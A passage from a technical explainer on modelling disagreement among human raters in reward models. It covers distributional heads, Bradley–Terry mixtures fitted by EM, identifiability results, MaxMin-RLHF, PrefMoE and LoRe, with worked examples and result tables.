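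They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each of 187 such prompts, a reward model scored one safe response and one harmful response. A harmful response tends to score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so it should get a wide distribution. A cautious developer could score each response by the 1% quantile of its distribution, a value close to the worst case, instead of the mean.

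| Reward model | Labels used in training | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
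| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical head improved substantially on the standard model, while the mean-and-variance head improved on it by about nine prompts. When scored by their means, both heads did worse than the standard model. The experiment is good evidence that a distributional head can detect large, systematic disagreement. But it used two sets of instructions, and a language model wrote half of the labels, so it provides little evidence about differences of taste between people.

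### Using several raters' labels for each pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested distributional heads on disagreement between real raters. The researchers obtained individual raters' labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose labels had previously been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four raters compare each of about 10,000 pairs and say whether one response is significantly better, one is slightly better, or the two are tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted score differences into the same preference categories. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% and 15% of pairs respectively, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

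Standard reward models scored these divisive pairs much as they scored pairs that raters agreed on. One trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when they were sharply divided. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

The team's own version of the mean-and-variance head, Mean-Var (KL), changes three things. First, it uses the strength of each preference. If D is A's reward minus B's, a D between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 means A is slightly better, and above 1.5 means A is significantly better. The same limits with negative signs apply when B is better. The model's distribution for D therefore implies a probability for each of the five labels.

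Second, training compares these five probabilities with the distribution of labels the raters gave the pair. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. If all four raters call a pair a tie, the best fit is a mean difference of zero with a small spread. A standard deviation of 0.25, for example, predicts 95% ties. If two raters say A is significantly better and two say the same of B, the mean difference is still zero but the spread has to be large. A standard deviation of 3 predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two responses equal rewards in both cases.

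Third, the head allows the two rewards to be correlated, because people tend to judge similar responses alike. During training, the variance of D is s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_A s_B. The correlation ρ is the share of the pair's raters who called it a tie, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned.

The thresholds also give the spreads a fixed unit, which plain comparisons don't. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the original head's choice probabilities unchanged. A developer therefore can't compare that head's spreads between two models. With fixed thresholds, the same doubling would change the predicted share of ties.

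Zhang and colleagues trained each type of model on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and tested it on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. Accuracy is the share of raters' choices that the model predicts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divisive, so guessing scores 0.5. For the mean-and-variance heads, the divisiveness score is higher when the means are closer and the spreads are wider. For Bradley–Terry models, it depends only on how close the rewards are.

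| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original mean-and-variance head | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var (KL) | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier (KL) | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

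The five-score classifier predicts the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It multiplies the predicted shares for 1 and 5 to measure how divisive the response is. It needs ratings of single responses, which MultiPref lacks.

Mean-Var (KL) matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry models and was better at finding divisive pairs. On HelpSteer2, its AUROC was only 0.009 higher than the original head's, which means little because the test set probably contained about 75 divisive pairs. Even the best AUROC in the table, 0.648, is modest, and a developer who used that model to find divisive pairs would miss many and wrongly flag many others. The original head's accuracy was unusually poor here, since it reached 68.4% in the HH-RLHF experiment.

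### Newer heads

Fang and colleagues set the unit of spread with two anchors, which are labels that record whether a response's utility is above a low threshold and above a high one. If utility is normally distributed, the probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine its mean and standard deviation. For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, probabilities of 84% and 50% give a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while probabilities of 60% and 40% give a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

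In practice, the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The researchers turned a single machine score for each response into its two labels. The spread therefore depends partly on how well the network can predict a machine's score, which may be unrelated to how much people differ.

Without anchors, a mean-and-variance head trained on the share of raters who preferred each response did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model, and its means and spreads were strongly correlated. Adding anchors weakened that correlation. When trained on MultiPref, the model with anchors was more accurate than Bradley–Terry on the RewardBench benchmark (80.4% vs. 71.7%) but slightly less accurate on the PPE-P benchmark (58.2% vs. 59.3%). Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the judges' scores.

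*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) removes the assumption about the distribution's shape. Its reward head is a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample in several steps. Running it 32 times per response gives 32 possible rewards, which can form any number of clusters. A version trained on 569,000 examples with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence averaged 66.2% across a set of reward-model benchmarks. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data averaged 62.3%, and an earlier model with a mean-and-variance head averaged 66.1%.

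Wang and colleagues also compared the sampled rewards with HelpSteer2's repeated ratings. Their baseline predicted the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. On helpfulness, the diffusion head was closer than the baseline to the real ratings by all three distance measures. On correctness, it was closer by one measure and slightly further away by the other two.

Its samples fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, and for 63.2% of those with both high and low ratings. Clusters were therefore more common where raters disagreed, but 36.8% of the polarised responses had none. These figures measure something different from Zhang and colleagues' AUROC, so they don't show which head is better at finding divisive items. They also come from the version trained on scores, not the one trained on comparisons.

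*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports similar trouble predicting disagreement. The predicted variances cluster around the middle of the range, and the models don't distinguish well between moderate and high disagreement. A model trained to predict the variance directly can overfit noise in the ratings, and predicting the full distribution often works better.

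### Where a wide spread comes from

Even a perfectly fitted spread would not separate taste from error. To see this, let the utility of a response y be

U(y) = μ(y) + s(y) z,

where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. In one population, each rater has a value of z for every response and keeps it for life. In another, raters draw a new z each time they look at a response. The share of people who choose A over B is the same in both, and it is exactly the probability that the mean-and-variance head predicts. The head therefore learns the same means and spreads from both populations, however much data it gets.

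This is an example of the limit on anonymous choices that Saravanan and colleagues proved. For two responses with equal means, the persistent disagreement τ is 1 in the first population and 0 in the second. The original head was not designed to distinguish the two populations, since Siththaranjan and colleagues explicitly count both noisy judgements and differences between people as hidden context.

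Having several raters per pair doesn't solve the problem. Four people who each label a pair once give a better estimate of how opinion divides, and the option of a tie helps to distinguish opposed raters from indifferent ones. But raters with firm, opposite views and raters whose strong views change from day to day would still produce the same frequencies for the five labels, and so the same Mean-Var (KL) fit. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in their data to individual preferences based on reading the examples, not on the spread.

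A wide spread can also come from the network's limitations. For example, raters might compare pairs of mathematical proofs in which one proof contains a subtle mistake. Every rater spots the mistake and picks the sound proof, but the network can't tell sound proofs from flawed ones. Proofs that are very similar in its inputs then seem to win and lose at random, and a wide distribution fits that pattern well. Even unlimited data wouldn't help if the network lacked the ability to check proofs.

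Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. They used their reward distributions to pick the best of several answers to problems that have a right answer, and measured how often the runner-up's sampled rewards exceeded the winner's. When they dropped the 30% of cases where this happened most often, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 50.8% to 57.0%, and the average gain over five sets of tasks was 2.8 points. Taste has little to do with whether a solution is correct, so here the distributions showed where the model was likely to be wrong.

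Their comparison with human ratings supports the same conclusion. For correctness, the share of responses with clustered samples rose from 37.6% when raters agreed to 62.0% when they were polarised, almost the same as for helpfulness. People can reasonably differ about how helpful an answer is, but when they score its correctness both high and low, it is more likely that somebody has missed something.

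### What a developer can do with the spread

A distributional head can flag divisive items for review, which makes sense whether the disagreement comes from taste or from error. Zhang and colleagues applied their five-score classifier to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts with the most divisive answers. In 21 of them, some chatbots had complied with a request that others refused, and in eight the request was ambiguous. The judge always preferred the chatbot that complied. The researchers recommend removing such prompts, because they penalise a chatbot for following a reasonable policy.

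Penalising wide distributions automatically is riskier. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean reward and found consistent but very small improvements, of less than 0.4 points. The penalty is reasonable if the spread reflects the model's mistakes or a conflict between helpfulness and harm. But if the spread reflects taste, the penalty lowers the scores of responses that some people value highly. For example, information about Pell Grants has a wide distribution because it matters greatly to a few students and mildly annoys the rest. The pooled model already ranks it lower than its average utility warrants, and scoring it by a low quantile could lower it further.

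A measure of spread also doesn't show which way opinion leans. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of an item that 20% of people label positive, while a model predicts that 80% will. The variance is 0.16 in both cases, so the model predicts the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority label.

The head also can't predict what a particular person wants, because its input contains only the prompt and the response. For the 100 raters who are firmly split between a long answer and a short one, a categorical head would at best give each answer a distribution with two peaks, one high and one low. Those two distributions would be the same for every user of the resulting chatbot, whichever answer they prefer. They also wouldn't show that the people who love the long answer are the ones who dislike the short one.

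## Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models gives each of K latent types its own reward function. Unlike a distributional head, it can therefore represent that the same people who like one response dislike another.

### One type per rater, or a fresh type each time

Let w_k be the share of type k and r_k its reward function. The probability that a rater of type k makes the choice recorded in comparison i is

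p_k(i) = σ( r_k(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r_k(xᵢ, bᵢ) ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are again the chosen and rejected responses. If each rater has one type and keeps it, the likelihood of the data is

L = Π_j Σ_k w_k Π_(i by j) p_k(i),

where the inner product runs over the comparisons that rater j made. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, define the mixture differently. In their version the probability of each choice is itself a weighted average over types, so the likelihood is

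L = Π_i Σ_k w_k p_k(i),

as if a person of a freshly drawn type answered every question.

One formula assumes that each rater keeps a single type, and the other that the type is redrawn for each question. Suppose there are two equally common types, one choosing the long answer with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If raters keep their types, a rater's choices on two such questions match 68% of the time. If the type is redrawn, they match 50% of the time, and knowing who the rater is doesn't help predict the next choice. The redrawn-type formula therefore models anonymous data. It fits equally well whether raters form two groups with fixed tastes or have tastes that change from question to question, so a developer who wants to capture taste needs the formula with one type per rater.

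### Expectation–maximisation

No formula gives the best-fitting types directly, because estimating a type's rewards requires knowing which raters belong to it, and working out which raters belong to it requires knowing its rewards. The usual method, expectation–maximisation (EM), starts with a guess at each type's rewards and share of the raters, then alternates between two steps.

The expectation step calculates responsibilities. The responsibility of type k for rater j is the probability that j belongs to k, given j's choices and the current guess:

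γ_jk = w_k Π_(i by j) p_k(i) / Σ_l w_l Π_(i by j) p_l(i).

The maximisation step refits each type. Its new share is its average responsibility over all raters, and its new reward function maximises

Σ_j γ_jk Σ_(i by j) log p_k(i).

This is ordinary reward-model training, except that each type's model gives more weight to the choices of raters who probably belong to that type. The algorithm then recalculates the responsibilities and repeats both steps until the results barely change. In the fresh-type version, each comparison has its own responsibilities.

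An exact round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so the result may depend on the starting guess. Fang and colleagues describe the methods for fitting mixtures as mostly empirical and list efficient algorithms with proven convergence among the open problems.

The two types from earlier choose the long answer with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If a rater picks the long answer in four comparisons out of five, the likelihood of those choices is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 under the long-answer type and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013 under the short-answer type. With equal shares, the responsibility of the long-answer type is 0.0819 / (0.0819 + 0.0013), or 0.985.

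A rater who chose by tossing a fair coin would also split five comparisons 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time, so the apparent near-certainty about the rater's taste could be due to chance.

| Long choices out of five | Responsibility of the long-answer type | Share of raters if the two types exist | Share of raters if everyone tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 16.4% | 3.1% |
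| 4 | 0.985 | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 0.800 | 12.8% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 0.200 | 12.8% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 0.015 | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 16.4% | 3.1% |

A responsibility compares a type only with the other types in the model. Here the model has no type for people without a preference, so it has to treat every rater as preferring either long answers or short ones. If we add a third type that picks either answer with probability 1/2 and give all three types equal shares, the long-answer type's responsibility for the same rater falls from 0.985 to 0.72, and the new type's responsibility is 0.27.

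### When there are no types

The table also suggests how fitting a mixture can reveal that its types don't exist. With types at 0.8 and 0.2, 74% of raters should have splits of 4–1 or 5–0, but only 37.5% of coin-tossers do. The fit is poor, and moving the two components closer together improves it. For 100 coin-tossers, the log-likelihood of the two-type model is on average about 36 lower than that of a single type that chooses at random. In general, if a model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of it matches the true process, then no other setting has a higher expected log-likelihood. When all raters share one reward function, the matching setting gives every component the same rewards.

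Suppose there are very many coin-tossers with five answers each, and EM starts from a guess of 0.8 and 0.2. The two probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34 after one round, 0.62 and 0.38 after two, and 0.60 and 0.40 after three. They then change much more slowly. The higher one takes about 13 rounds to reach 0.55 and more than 300 to reach 0.51, so a developer who stops early will still find two apparent types.

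All of this requires several answers per rater. If each rater answers once, types at 0.8 and 0.2 predict the same even split as coin-tossing, so fitting does not move the components together. Even with five answers per rater, chance can separate the components when the number of raters is limited. In roughly one in six samples of 100 coin-tossers, the best-fitting components are at 59% and 41% or further apart.

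In PRISM, almost every comparison involves its own pair of responses, so a large enough network can reproduce every training choice, including mistakes. In a mixture of two such networks, each can memorise the choices of the raters it starts with, so the types found depend on an arbitrary starting guess. A component may also make up for a wrong assumption about noise. Suppose all raters have the same taste but click at random 5% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model can't fit this well, because it predicts almost no mistakes when one response is far better. Adding a second component that gives nearly equal rewards to all responses improves the likelihood, even though it corresponds to no group of people.

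Finally, the developer usually sets K in advance. A model with K = 2 returns two reward functions however many tastes the raters have. It does so even if their tastes differ by degrees, which continuous weights for each rater would describe better. The developer can test whether the model with K = 2 predicts the same raters' held-out choices better than a model with K = 1.

### What comparisons can identify

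Even with unlimited data and a perfect algorithm, comparisons cannot fully determine a mixture's parameters. The names of the types are arbitrary, so swapping the two types' rewards and shares gives the same likelihood. Statisticians call this label switching. It is harmless, and they treat solutions that differ only in their labels as the same. Each type's rewards also have their own arbitrary zero point.

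*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proved that anonymous pairwise comparisons leave more than this undetermined. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by choosing the top response, then the best of the rest, and so on. In the paper's counterexample, all responses except one, A, have equal rewards. The simplest version has two equally common types, one preferring A to any other response with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. A wins 60% of its comparisons, and all other pairs split evenly. Types with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same results.

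Collecting several answers from each rater helps distinguish these populations. If each rater compares A with two other responses, A wins both comparisons for 45% of raters in the 0.9 and 0.3 population, and for 40% in the 0.8 and 0.4 population. Recovering both probabilities and the share of raters in one type takes at least three such comparisons per rater, because there are three unknowns and each answer adds one equation. With K types there are 2K − 1 unknowns, so five types would need at least nine answers per rater.

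A ranking also links several judgements by one person. Zhao and Xia show that rankings of four responses always identify a mixture of two types, up to the labels of the types and the zero point of each type's scores. InstructGPT's raters ranked at least four responses at a time, as the theorem requires, but the theorem assumes a fixed list of responses, not new text for every prompt. Zhao and Xia also show that if rankings are the only data, identifying three types in every case requires rankings of at least six responses.

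Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry components is generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise comparisons if there are at least five responses and the data cover every pair. This holds even for the fresh-type version, with no information about who answered. Counting unknowns and equations shows why five responses matter. With five responses, each type has four free reward differences, so with the unknown share there are nine unknowns, and the ten pairs give ten equations. With four responses, there would be seven unknowns and only six equations.

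These equations aren't linear, so having enough of them doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues rewrote them as polynomials and used a result from algebraic geometry. Under certain conditions, if one well-behaved example has exactly two solutions, then so does almost every other case. They checked one example with computer algebra and found only two solutions, the original types and the same types with their labels swapped. For more than five responses, they added responses one at a time and showed that each new one leads to linear equations for its two rewards.

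"Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so if you drew the types' rewards and shares at random from a continuous distribution, you would hit an exception with probability zero. This makes the theorem compatible with Zhao and Xia's counterexample, but the exceptions include an important case, in which two types are equally common and exactly opposed. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two populations. In one, half the people like responses A and B and half dislike both. In the other, half like A and dislike B, and half do the reverse. Every pair of responses splits 50–50 in both populations, so you can't tell from the data whether the people who like A also like B or dislike it.

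Real populations are rarely split exactly in half, but a nearly even split is almost as bad. Suppose 51% of people like response A and 49% dislike it, and people choose a response over a neutral one 80% of the time if they like it and 20% of the time if they dislike it. Then B beats a neutral response 50.6% of the time if the people who like A also like B, and 49.4% of the time if they dislike B and the others like it. It would take about 7,000 comparisons of B with the neutral response for this gap to reach two standard errors. If each rater's type stays the same across comparisons, a few dozen people answering once about A and once about B would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

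Preference datasets for chatbots also don't meet the theorem's conditions. Community Alignment has four responses per prompt rather than the five that the theorem requires, and Fang and colleagues note that comparisons in machine learning usually split into separate groups, one for each prompt. A shared reward function connects these groups, so whether the types are identifiable depends on the assumptions built into that function about how tastes carry over between prompts. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether mixtures of three or more types are identifiable.

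### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a mixture of reward models to train a single language model for a divided population. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. Let a group make up a share η of the population. Its alignment gap is the difference between the score it would get from a policy trained on its own reward and the score it gets from a policy trained on the pooled reward. In both cases the score is the group's average reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that

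alignment gap ≥ c · ε (1 − η) / β²,

where β is the strength of the penalty and c collects constants that depend on the features and the training problem. ε measures how distinctive the group's choice probabilities are. It is the distance between this group and some reference group, minus the largest distance between any other group and that reference group, and the theorem requires it to be positive.

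The theorem therefore implies that a policy trained on one reward must give a sufficiently distinctive group less than it could have had. The bound grows as the group gets smaller, but is only about twice as high for a group of 1% as for a group of 50%. The proof also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that a single reward function reproduces the pooled choice probabilities. The second assumption usually holds only approximately, because a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of them, as Shirali and colleagues prove.

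The proposed remedy first uses an EM algorithm to fit a reward model to each type. Training then repeatedly finds the type with the lowest score under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that type's reward.

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues built a dataset from film reviews in which 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive sentiment and 20% preferred brevity. A classifier determined the first group's choices, and text length determined the second's. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained on the pooled reward, and positive, short reviews when trained with MaxMin.

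In the larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters, each of whom followed one of two written preferences. The test used three such pairs of preferences, P1 to P3, and training used 60 raters per pair, 30 from each group. With K set to 2, EM had put every rater in the right group by the fourth round. On P1, a pooled reward model's accuracy for one group fell from 70% when the groups were the same size to 42% when the other group was ten times as large.

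They then trained a language model with seven billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 50 prompts with those of the untrained model. Each cell below gives the trained model's win percentage, judged first by one group's tastes and then by the other's. In the 10:1 row, the second group is the minority.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
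| Pooled reward, even mix | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Pooled reward, 10:1 mix | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The contrast with the 10:1 mix is large, but MaxMin's reward models came from an even mix of raters, so the even row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the second group gains 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of one win rate is around 7 points, so the consistency across the three pairs is better evidence than any one difference.

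These experiments show that the method works when there are two types, each rater clearly belongs to one of them, and the developer knows how many there are. They don't test what happens when there are no types, and in that case the algorithm can report types that don't exist. Instead of calculating responsibilities between 0 and 1, the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues assigns each rater wholly to the type that best explains their choices. Suppose all raters choose between a long and a short answer by tossing a coin, five times each. The algorithm can put those who chose the long answer three or more times in one type and the rest in the other. On average, the first group chose the long answer 69% of the time and the second 31%. Refitting the types to these rates doesn't change any assignments, so the algorithm stops and reports two types. With responsibilities between 0 and 1, the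 two components would have kept moving closer to each other.

More answers per rater reduce this illusion but don't remove it. With 19 answers, the median number of comparisons per rater in PRISM, the two types would settle at 59% and 41%. With 67, the median in Community Alignment, they would settle at 55% and 45%.

### The worst-off type

Training for the worst-off type requires comparing rewards between types, but choices don't provide a common zero point for those rewards. For example, a short answer might give type A a reward of 0 and type B a reward of 3, while a long answer gives A 2 and B 1.

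| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 2 |
| Type B | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest reward after adding 5 to type A | 3 | 1 |
| Average reward | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average reward after adding 5 to type A | 4 | 4 |

The long answer is better for the worst-off type. Adding 5 to both of A's rewards doesn't change A's predicted choices, but it makes B the worst-off type whichever answer is given, so the short answer is now better for the worst-off type. The two answers have the same average reward as each other both before and after the change.

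Shirali and colleagues generalised this into an argument for averages. They looked for ways of combining the types' rewards that rank responses in the same order for every set of rewards consistent with the data. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums plus a constant qualify. This rules out both maximising the lowest reward and using the Nash rule, which multiplies people's utilities. Among weighted sums, they favour the plain average across users because any other weighting would count some people more than others.

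Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, citing the economist Amartya Sen. Under this rule, a society maximises the utility of its worst-off member. The case for the rule is clearest when a majority gains a little and a minority loses a lot. If 90% of users gain one unit from a change and 10% lose five, the average rises by 0.4, so a developer who maximises the average makes the change.

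An egalitarian can accept the proposition, which shows that we can't identify who is worst off from choice data, and still reject it as a reason not to care about them. Averaging also requires information beyond the choices, because it assumes that one unit of reward matters equally to everyone. The egalitarian could therefore ask for better data, such as ratings of how bad each person would find a response, on a scale that means the same thing to everyone. They could also give a vulnerable group a larger fixed weight. Shirali and colleagues allow such weighted sums, but the larger weight needs a separate justification.

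A developer could also set each type's zero at the average reward of the starting model's answers. The worst-off type is then the one that has gained least from training. This rule is clear and usable, but it measures improvement, not how well off each type is. Training might focus entirely on a type that the starting model already served well, because that type would have little to gain.

The rule is risky when one of the fitted types is really noise. Suppose a component has collected careless raters and its rewards are almost the same for every response. No policy can improve its average reward. If gains are measured from the starting model, this component's gain is always zero, so the lowest gain in the population can never be positive. Any change to the policy incurs the penalty without raising that minimum, so the best solution is to keep the starting model. The careless raters would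 then block improvements for everyone else. If zero were set elsewhere, the component might never have the lowest value, and training would ignore it.

A noise component that has memorised raters' slips would be worse than a flat one, because training could favour whatever features those mistakes happened to share. Averaging rewards across components limits the damage from either kind. A flat component adds the same amount to every response's score, which leaves their order unchanged, and a component of memorised slips influences the average only in proportion to its share of the mixture. A developer therefore needs evidence that the raters in a small type would make similar choices again before giving that type special protection.

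### Experts that don't correspond to raters

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use several reward functions in another way. Their raters compare short recordings of simulated robots, called trajectories, and the resulting reward trains a robot controller. The model has four reward networks, called experts. A further network, the router, assigns each trajectory a set of weights g_k that sum to one, and the trajectory's reward is

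r(trajectory) = Σ_k g_k(trajectory) · r_k(trajectory).

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two trajectories' rewards into a choice probability.

PrefMoE differs from both mixture likelihoods because it averages rewards instead of choice probabilities. Suppose one expert scores a trajectory 2 units above the alternative, another scores it 6 units below, and the router gives the experts weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for both trajectories. The combined difference is zero, so the model predicts a 50–50 split. If 75% of raters had the first expert's preferences and 25% had the second's, they would choose the trajectory about 66% of the time. Since the router's only input is the trajectory, PrefMoE has no person term and gives the same reward for every rater. It is therefore a pooled reward model with a more elaborate network.

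Yuan and colleagues nevertheless found that PrefMoE handled unreliable labels well. They took labels from 100 crowdworkers on six simulated walking and running tasks and flipped a further 30% of them at random. Controllers trained with PrefMoE kept 88% of the score they reached before the flips, compared with 74% for controllers trained with a single expert. RIME-offline, which treats noise most directly by filtering out suspicious labels, kept about 89%, although from a lower starting score.

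Yuan and colleagues suggest that the router protects the specialised experts by sending corrupted comparisons to a general-purpose one. It is hard to see how it could do this reliably, because the labels were flipped at random and the router doesn't receive them. It could at most memorise particular trajectories from training. Four experts also have more parameters than one, and averaging several networks tends to reduce the effect of random errors in each. Comparing the model with a single network of the same total size, or with a plain average of four networks, would help show how much the router contributes.

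Another experiment fits the idea of different tastes better. It kept the number of comparisons constant and varied the number of raters. With 10 raters, PrefMoE and the single-expert model did about equally well. With 100, the single-expert model got much worse, while PrefMoE hardly changed. More raters bring more tastes but can also bring more careless work, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

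The experts most likely represent kinds of trajectory, or criteria that matter more for some trajectories than for others. For a one-legged hopping robot, the researchers report that one expert seemed to specialise in a stable gait and another in forward progress. Every rater may apply both criteria, depending on what the robot is doing, or two groups of raters may have different priorities. One could test between these explanations by checking whether each rater's choices consistently match the same expert's predictions when the two experts' predictions differ. The router's weights can't be used for this, because two raters who watch the same recordings and choose differently get identical weights.

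## Rater-specific weights on shared reward functions

A mixture model sorts raters into a few types. If tastes differ by degrees, it makes more sense to give each known rater their own list of numbers. In the most flexible version, a free embedding, the model stores a vector e_u for each rater u, and the reward becomes r(x, y, e_u). Training adjusts the vectors and the network together, and the network can combine e_u with the text in any way. Such a flexible model is hard to fit when each rater has supplied only a few dozen comparisons.

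The low-rank form is much more restrictive. It uses K reward functions φ₁ to φ_K that all raters share, and a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

If φ₁ measured brevity and φ₂ formality, the weights (2, −1) would describe someone who wants brief, casual answers.

This form also covers some models that give each rater an ideal point a_u and reward responses whose position z is close to it. These models suit people who want medium-length answers. If the reward is minus the squared distance, it expands to −|z|² + 2a_u·z − |a_u|². The last term cancels when one rater compares two responses, leaving a weighted sum of shared functions, with the same weight on |z|² for everyone.

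### How raters borrow strength from one another

Raters' preferences can be arranged in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each comparison, where each cell holds the log-odds that the rater picks the first response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cell in rater u's row equals w_u · d, where w_u contains the rater's weights on the shared reward functions φ, and d is the first response's values of φ minus the second's. This example has two shared functions, length and formality, and the fourth rater is new.

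| Rater (weights on length, formality) | Long vs. short | Formal vs. casual | Long and formal vs. short and casual | Long and casual vs. short and formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Third (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| New (unknown) | ? | ? | 1 | 3 |

For each of the first three raters, the third column is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. If the new rater follows the same pattern, the two numbers they supplied determine the missing cells, 2 and −1, even though they have never made those comparisons.

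The rank of the table is the smallest K that reproduces it exactly. A table of 1,000 raters and 1,000 comparisons has a million cells, but if its rank is 5, about 10,000 numbers determine all of them.

In real data, most cells are empty, and the rest each hold one noisy choice instead of the log-odds. In PRISM, nearly every column has a single entry, so a developer can't link one rater to another from the table alone. The developer then has to compute the shared functions from the text, so that similar responses get similar values.

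### LoRe

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, appeared in 2025. It passes each prompt and response through a pretrained reward model and takes the 4,096 numbers that feed the model's final layer. This embedding, e(x, y), stays fixed. Each shared function is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, which gives

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u,

where V is a matrix with 4,096 rows and K columns. A rater's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Training looks for the V and the weights that make the observed choices most probable, averaging first within each rater so that prolific raters don't dominate. For a new rater, LoRe freezes V and fits only the K weights.

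LoRe was tested on three datasets, with K chosen between 2 and 50 using validation data. The table shows its accuracy in predicting held-out choices by raters whose data were not used to fit V.

| Collection | Raters (training / new) | Comparisons per rater (training / new) | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 / 1,000, simulated | 45 / 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
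| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 / 20, real | 150 / 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 / 643, real | about 4 / about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Each simulated rater in PersonalLLM scores responses with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, exactly as LoRe's rule requires, although the ten models' scores need not be exact weighted sums of LoRe's 4,096 numbers. The raters also never make mistakes, because each always prefers the response with the higher weighted score. This test shows that the fitting procedure can work on error-free raters whose weights follow its rule. The Reddit data come from real workers. However, LoRe's lead over the pooled model there fell from 6.2 points with 100 training comparisons per rater to 2.4 points with 150, so much of it may depend on how well the pooled model was fitted.

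The most striking result, LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM from about four comparisons per new rater, is disputed. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code and found that it stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists. The rejected responses therefore reached the embedding model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and a model could pick the winner by its punctuation. Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this bug and about 59% once they formatted both responses the same way, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that LoRe's developers told them privately that the bug had affected the published accuracies.

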